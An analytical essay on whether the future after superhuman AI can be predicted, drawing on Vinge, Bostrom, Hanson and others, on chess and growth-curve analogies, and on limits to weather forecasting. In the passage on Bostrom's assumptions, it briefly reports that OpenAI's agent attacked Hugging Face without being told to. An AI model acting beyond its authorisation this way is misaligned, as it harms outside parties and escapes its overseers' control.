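Vinge liked both stories about interstellar empires and hard science fiction, which tries to respect what scientists know. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke (2003), in an interview for *Strange Horizons*, that the two conflict. A realistic interstellar empire would probably belong to beings greater than human, and neither he nor his readers are such beings. Earlier writers could put these beings millions of years in the future, but by the 1990s careful extrapolation suggested they could appear within a lifetime. In his later novels he replaced the nuclear war of his 1983 column with a galaxy divided into Zones, some of which limit progress, so that characters with roughly human abilities could still have adventures.

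The editor John W. Campbell had raised this problem with Vinge much earlier. Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" was about amplified intelligence, and when he proposed a sequel with a superintelligent human, Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story. *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calls this silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed.

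The blog's comparison misses Campbell's point, because a rocket isn't cleverer than the person describing it. But Campbell was only partly right. A character who merely thinks fast is quite easy to write, because the author can spend a month working out an answer that the character gives in a second. The author can't, however, come up with an idea that no human could have had.

### Predicting the winner of a chess game

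The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. If they could have predicted its move in every position, they could have played those moves and been as strong as the machine. Vinge is right to the extent that nobody can predict in detail the choices of a much better player.

A chess player rated 800 Elo points above her opponent should score about 99 points in 100 games, so a spectator can still predict the result without knowing how she will win. The prediction gets safer as the gap in ability widens, which is the opposite of what the argument for unknowability suggests.

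To predict how a chess game will end, a spectator needs to know what the player is trying to do. In giveaway chess, a player wins by losing all her pieces. A spectator who doesn't know whether a brilliant player is playing ordinary or giveaway chess cannot say whether she will finish with most of her pieces or none. Whether we can foresee the future after superhuman minds appear therefore depends a good deal on whether we will know their goals.

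### What Bostrom thought he could foresee

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. Vinge remarked that most people he met doubted that machines could ever match a human mind, but that these critics most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

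In "Singularity and Predictability", part of *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people had combined under the word "singularity": Verticality (very fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but each could be true without the others. Bostrom called Unpredictability "a very strong claim" because it means that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. Someone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help.

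He then predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would reach the nearest star in under nine years. If several independent agents competed, he thought economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour. Above all, he expected the first superintelligence to have whatever values its builders gave it and enough power to make the world fit them. He thought that a forecaster could list the values its builders might plausibly hold and expect the future to settle on one of the corresponding outcomes. For example, a superintelligence might be able to turn the universe into park benches, but that outcome seems unlikely because it is hard to see why anyone would give it that goal.

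Bostrom granted that we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter best served a given value, or imagine what living in it would be like. But he thought Vinge had shown only something like a goldfish's ignorance of human feelings, not that we could predict nothing at all.

His argument is weakest where it assumes that the builders make no serious mistake. In 1998 he could imagine them choosing a system's values and building them in. Wright (2026) writes that today's neural networks are so hard to understand from the inside that their exact behavior is hard to predict, and that they have already surprised people. OpenAI's agent, for example, attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling it to. If builders can't reliably choose a system's goals, or even check them, the spectator no longer knows which kind of chess she is watching. This uncertainty has also begun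 well before machines surpass people in general, so prediction may not become hard at the same point that superhuman minds appear.

Vinge anticipated some of this in his 1998 replies, where he suggested watching how engineers build large systems. He thought the singularity probably wouldn't happen if they kept to conventional software engineering, but probably would if they turned to less deterministic methods modelled on biology. In that case, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Fourteen years later, neural networks took over image recognition. This is only one successful forecast, and it was loosely worded, but Vinge made it while believing that the future past a certain point couldn't be predicted.

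### Limits that still bind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that an event can be predictable without being certain. In 1996 nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Likewise, to predict what happens once superhuman minds exist, a forecaster needs only good reasons to think some outcomes more probable than others, and physics can provide some of those reasons by ruling certain outcomes out.

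Special relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone, however clever, will send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so working out the consequences of familiar theories can reveal new limits. Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer.

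Nielsen conceded that these limits are "arguably not so interesting", and that he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies. Vinge accepted the examples but replied that extreme successes remained possible. Their positions are compatible, because nearly everything that people hope for or fear from AI could happen without faster-than-light signals.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued for limits on the grounds that every singularity can be made non-singular "by a simple resistive term". This is true only if the resistance eventually grows faster than the feedback. The drain of 3% a year on dx/dt = 0.02x² still allowed a blow-up if x started high enough. Subtracting 0.0002x³ instead makes x level off at 100.

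The philosopher Max More argued that the economy would slow a superintelligence down. It would need money, the cooperation of slower people and companies, and the results of experiments that take time. He expected it to have to work mostly at their pace, and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". His objection is about the speed of change rather than its predictability, but slower change does give forecasters time to correct themselves.

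Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to bring the singularity about, thought that all such reasoning carries over assumptions from the present world. Economists assume several agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, and he asked whether there would be more than one agent, or any conflict. This is a fair challenge to Bostrom's point about competition, and Bostrom himself suspected there might be no competitors. But Yudkowsky also made predictions when he called the singularity rapid, complete and probably good, as did Vinge when he said the human era will end.

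### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge had compared our grasp of superhuman minds to a goldfish's grasp of us. Hanson replied in the same collection that a mind isn't always incomprehensible to less intelligent ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought the future was obscured by the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than hidden behind a sharp horizon.

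This is a strong reply to the claim that we couldn't understand such minds even in principle, but it is a weaker argument about forecasting, because understanding takes time. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours, a speed Vinge used as an example, does a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. People might be able to follow each of its ideas if somebody explained them, but still learn what it had decided only after it had acted.

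In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, the programmer Hal Finney uses the animal comparison to make the opposite point. He notes that insects can predict the part of human behaviour that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from us. People might similarly foresee some simple facts about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

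Insects have instincts suited to large animals because, over very many generations, those with poorly suited instincts left fewer descendants, not because they reasoned about large animals. The dodo, which had never met a person, did not run from sailors. Humans meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would be in the same position unless their theories could prepare them for something they had never met. Hanson's argument about abstract thought matters most here.

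Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than ours but has extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. He stood by a milder claim, that progress after such minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He even agreed that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". These concessions left little of the claim that the future is unpredictable, but he returned to it five years later, when he told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

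Hanson thought the milder claim settled most of the dispute, and he turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people accept that a billion years of improving technology could produce a world we can't now picture, but that Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson wanted an argument for why it would happen so quickly. He pointed out that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains got no faster, and that faster computers had not sped it up much, which Aghion, Jones and Jones also noted later. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to matter. When Vinge would not commit to a mechanism, Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

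### Fast and predictable

Replying to Bostrom, Vinge had called very fast progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, so he too treated speed as separate from unknowability. Each often occurs without the other. Bacteria in a rich broth may double every twenty minutes, yet a biologist can predict quite accurately how many there will be in three hours. A share price may barely move all year, though no one can say which way it will go tomorrow.

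An exponential is among the easiest curves to extrapolate, since a forecaster needs only its present value and its doubling time. Hanson forecast explosive growth in *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998), reasoning from the supply of investment and the demand for it that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode in about a century and a half. *Predictions from Philosophy* (Bostrom, 1997) proposes a kind of philosophy aimed at prediction, and it opens with the apparently exponential growth of technology.

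A dated forecast such as Kurzweil's 2045 needs evidence that the trend will continue and that the chosen level matters. The claim that forecasting fails after 2045 needs evidence that something will happen then that makes forecasting fail. Data on the price of computing cannot provide that evidence, even if the trend continues. A person can consistently make both kinds of claim, as Vinge did in 1993.

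Fast growth does make it harder to forecast the level of a quantity, because small errors in the growth rate become large errors in the level. If a capability doubles every four months, it will be 8 times its present level in a year and 512 times in three years. If it doubles every seven months, the figures are 3.3 and 35. A forecaster who assumes the wrong one of these rates will be off by a factor of 2.4 after one year and nearly 15 after three. For an economy, confusing 2% annual growth with 3% produces an error of about 3% after three years.

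Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, has compared forecasting AI to looking into fog. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* quotes him as saying that one can see clearly for a year or two and then not at all. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* has a fuller version of the remarks, which ties the comparison to exponential growth. The comparison fits fairly well because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light. A walker therefore sees about the same distance ahead wherever he stands, and never reaches a point where visibility ends.

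### A limit four doublings ahead

At one doubling every four months, Hinton's limit of one or two years is three to six doublings. Suppose, as an illustration and not a published estimate, that people can foresee the consequences of four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase, but no more.

If a forecaster can see four doublings ahead, she can see 28 months ahead when the doubling time is seven months and 16 months ahead when it is four. Faster growth therefore shortens foresight, which matters to anyone whose plans take two years. But if the doubling time is constant, she can always see the same number of months ahead. For example, if METR's time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, she can at first foresee growth up to 256 hours, which is reached in month 16. A horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year, becomes foreseeable in month 12 and is reached in month 28. Every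 higher level of ability also becomes foreseeable 16 months before it is reached, so there is no date on which foresight ends.

Under hyperbolic growth, doublings get shorter as the infinity approaches. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before the infinity, so four doublings take fifteen sixteenths of that time. The table compares exponential and hyperbolic growth when the next doubling takes four months in both, so the hyperbola reaches infinity in eight months.

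| Months from now | Foresight with constant doubling | Foresight with a hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 | 16 months | 1.9 months |
| 7 | 16 months | 0.9 months |
| 8 | 16 months | none |

The same happens with every growth law that reaches infinity at a finite date, though the fraction differs. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in one version of AI 2027, four doublings always take 34% of the time left. With double-exponential growth, the distance we can foresee shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If each round of the feedback loop takes some minimum time, so that ability ends up doubling every week, foresight shrinks to four weeks and stays there, which would make governing very difficult but still leave some ability to plan.

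All of this assumes that our ability to forecast keeps pace with the growth we are forecasting. Vinge's argument implies that forecasting instead fails at a fixed level, when machines become smarter than people. Even plain exponential growth reaches a fixed level, on that level's threshold date. Whether there is a date beyond which we can't predict the future therefore depends less on the shape of the curve than on whether forecasters improve.

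Several people in the 1990s thought that the limit of prediction depends on the observer. In an email headed "Re: Black Goo", Bostrom (1997) noted that a singularity defined by the failure of prediction depends on who is predicting, and when. It would not happen for him if he found something meaningful to predict, so he suggested calling it "the horizon". Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" for a similar reason, and thought most people had already passed theirs. Michael Lorrey wrote to an email list that people would see further along the curve as their intelligence was amplified, so the singularity would always lie ahead of them.

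Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected the change to be as large as the step from chimpanzee to human, too large for an ordinary mind to adapt to. He also wondered whether someone who changed enough to keep up would still be the same person. A child grows out of an embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had kept up. Lorrey's moving limit may well be fixed for people who stay as they are.

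### The weather forecaster's limit

The limit on weather forecasts moves forward with the present. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is no better than a guess. Suppose an error doubles every two days and ruins the forecast once it is 32 times its original size. The forecast is then useful for five doublings, or ten days. On Monday the limit falls on Thursday of the following week, and on Tuesday it falls on that Friday, so every day comes within forecasting range before it arrives.

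If errors double every two days, halving the starting error extends a forecast by two days, and cutting it a thousandfold extends it by about twenty. But Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere, errors at smaller scales double faster, so each halving adds less time than the one before. The gains can then add up to a finite total, and he put the limit for detailed forecasts at roughly two weeks. Forecasters haven't reached that limit yet, and forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade since 1998, when Chislenko listed weather forecasting among the things whose progress had already "ground to a halt".

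A weather forecaster can still make some predictions more than two weeks ahead. She can't say whether it will rain in Cleveland on 14 July next year, but she can say that July will be warmer than January, much as a chess spectator can predict the winner without knowing the moves.

An event horizon limits knowledge more strictly than the limits on weather forecasting do. An astronaut hovering outside a black hole learns nothing more about the inside by waiting or by using a better telescope, and she cannot measure even an average over the interior. She can see what is there only by falling in. If Vinge's strong claim is right, people who remain merely human are in her position with respect to superhuman minds. If their foresight is instead limited like a meteorologist's, better measurements and theories will show them more of what is coming, though perhaps only a few doublings at a time.
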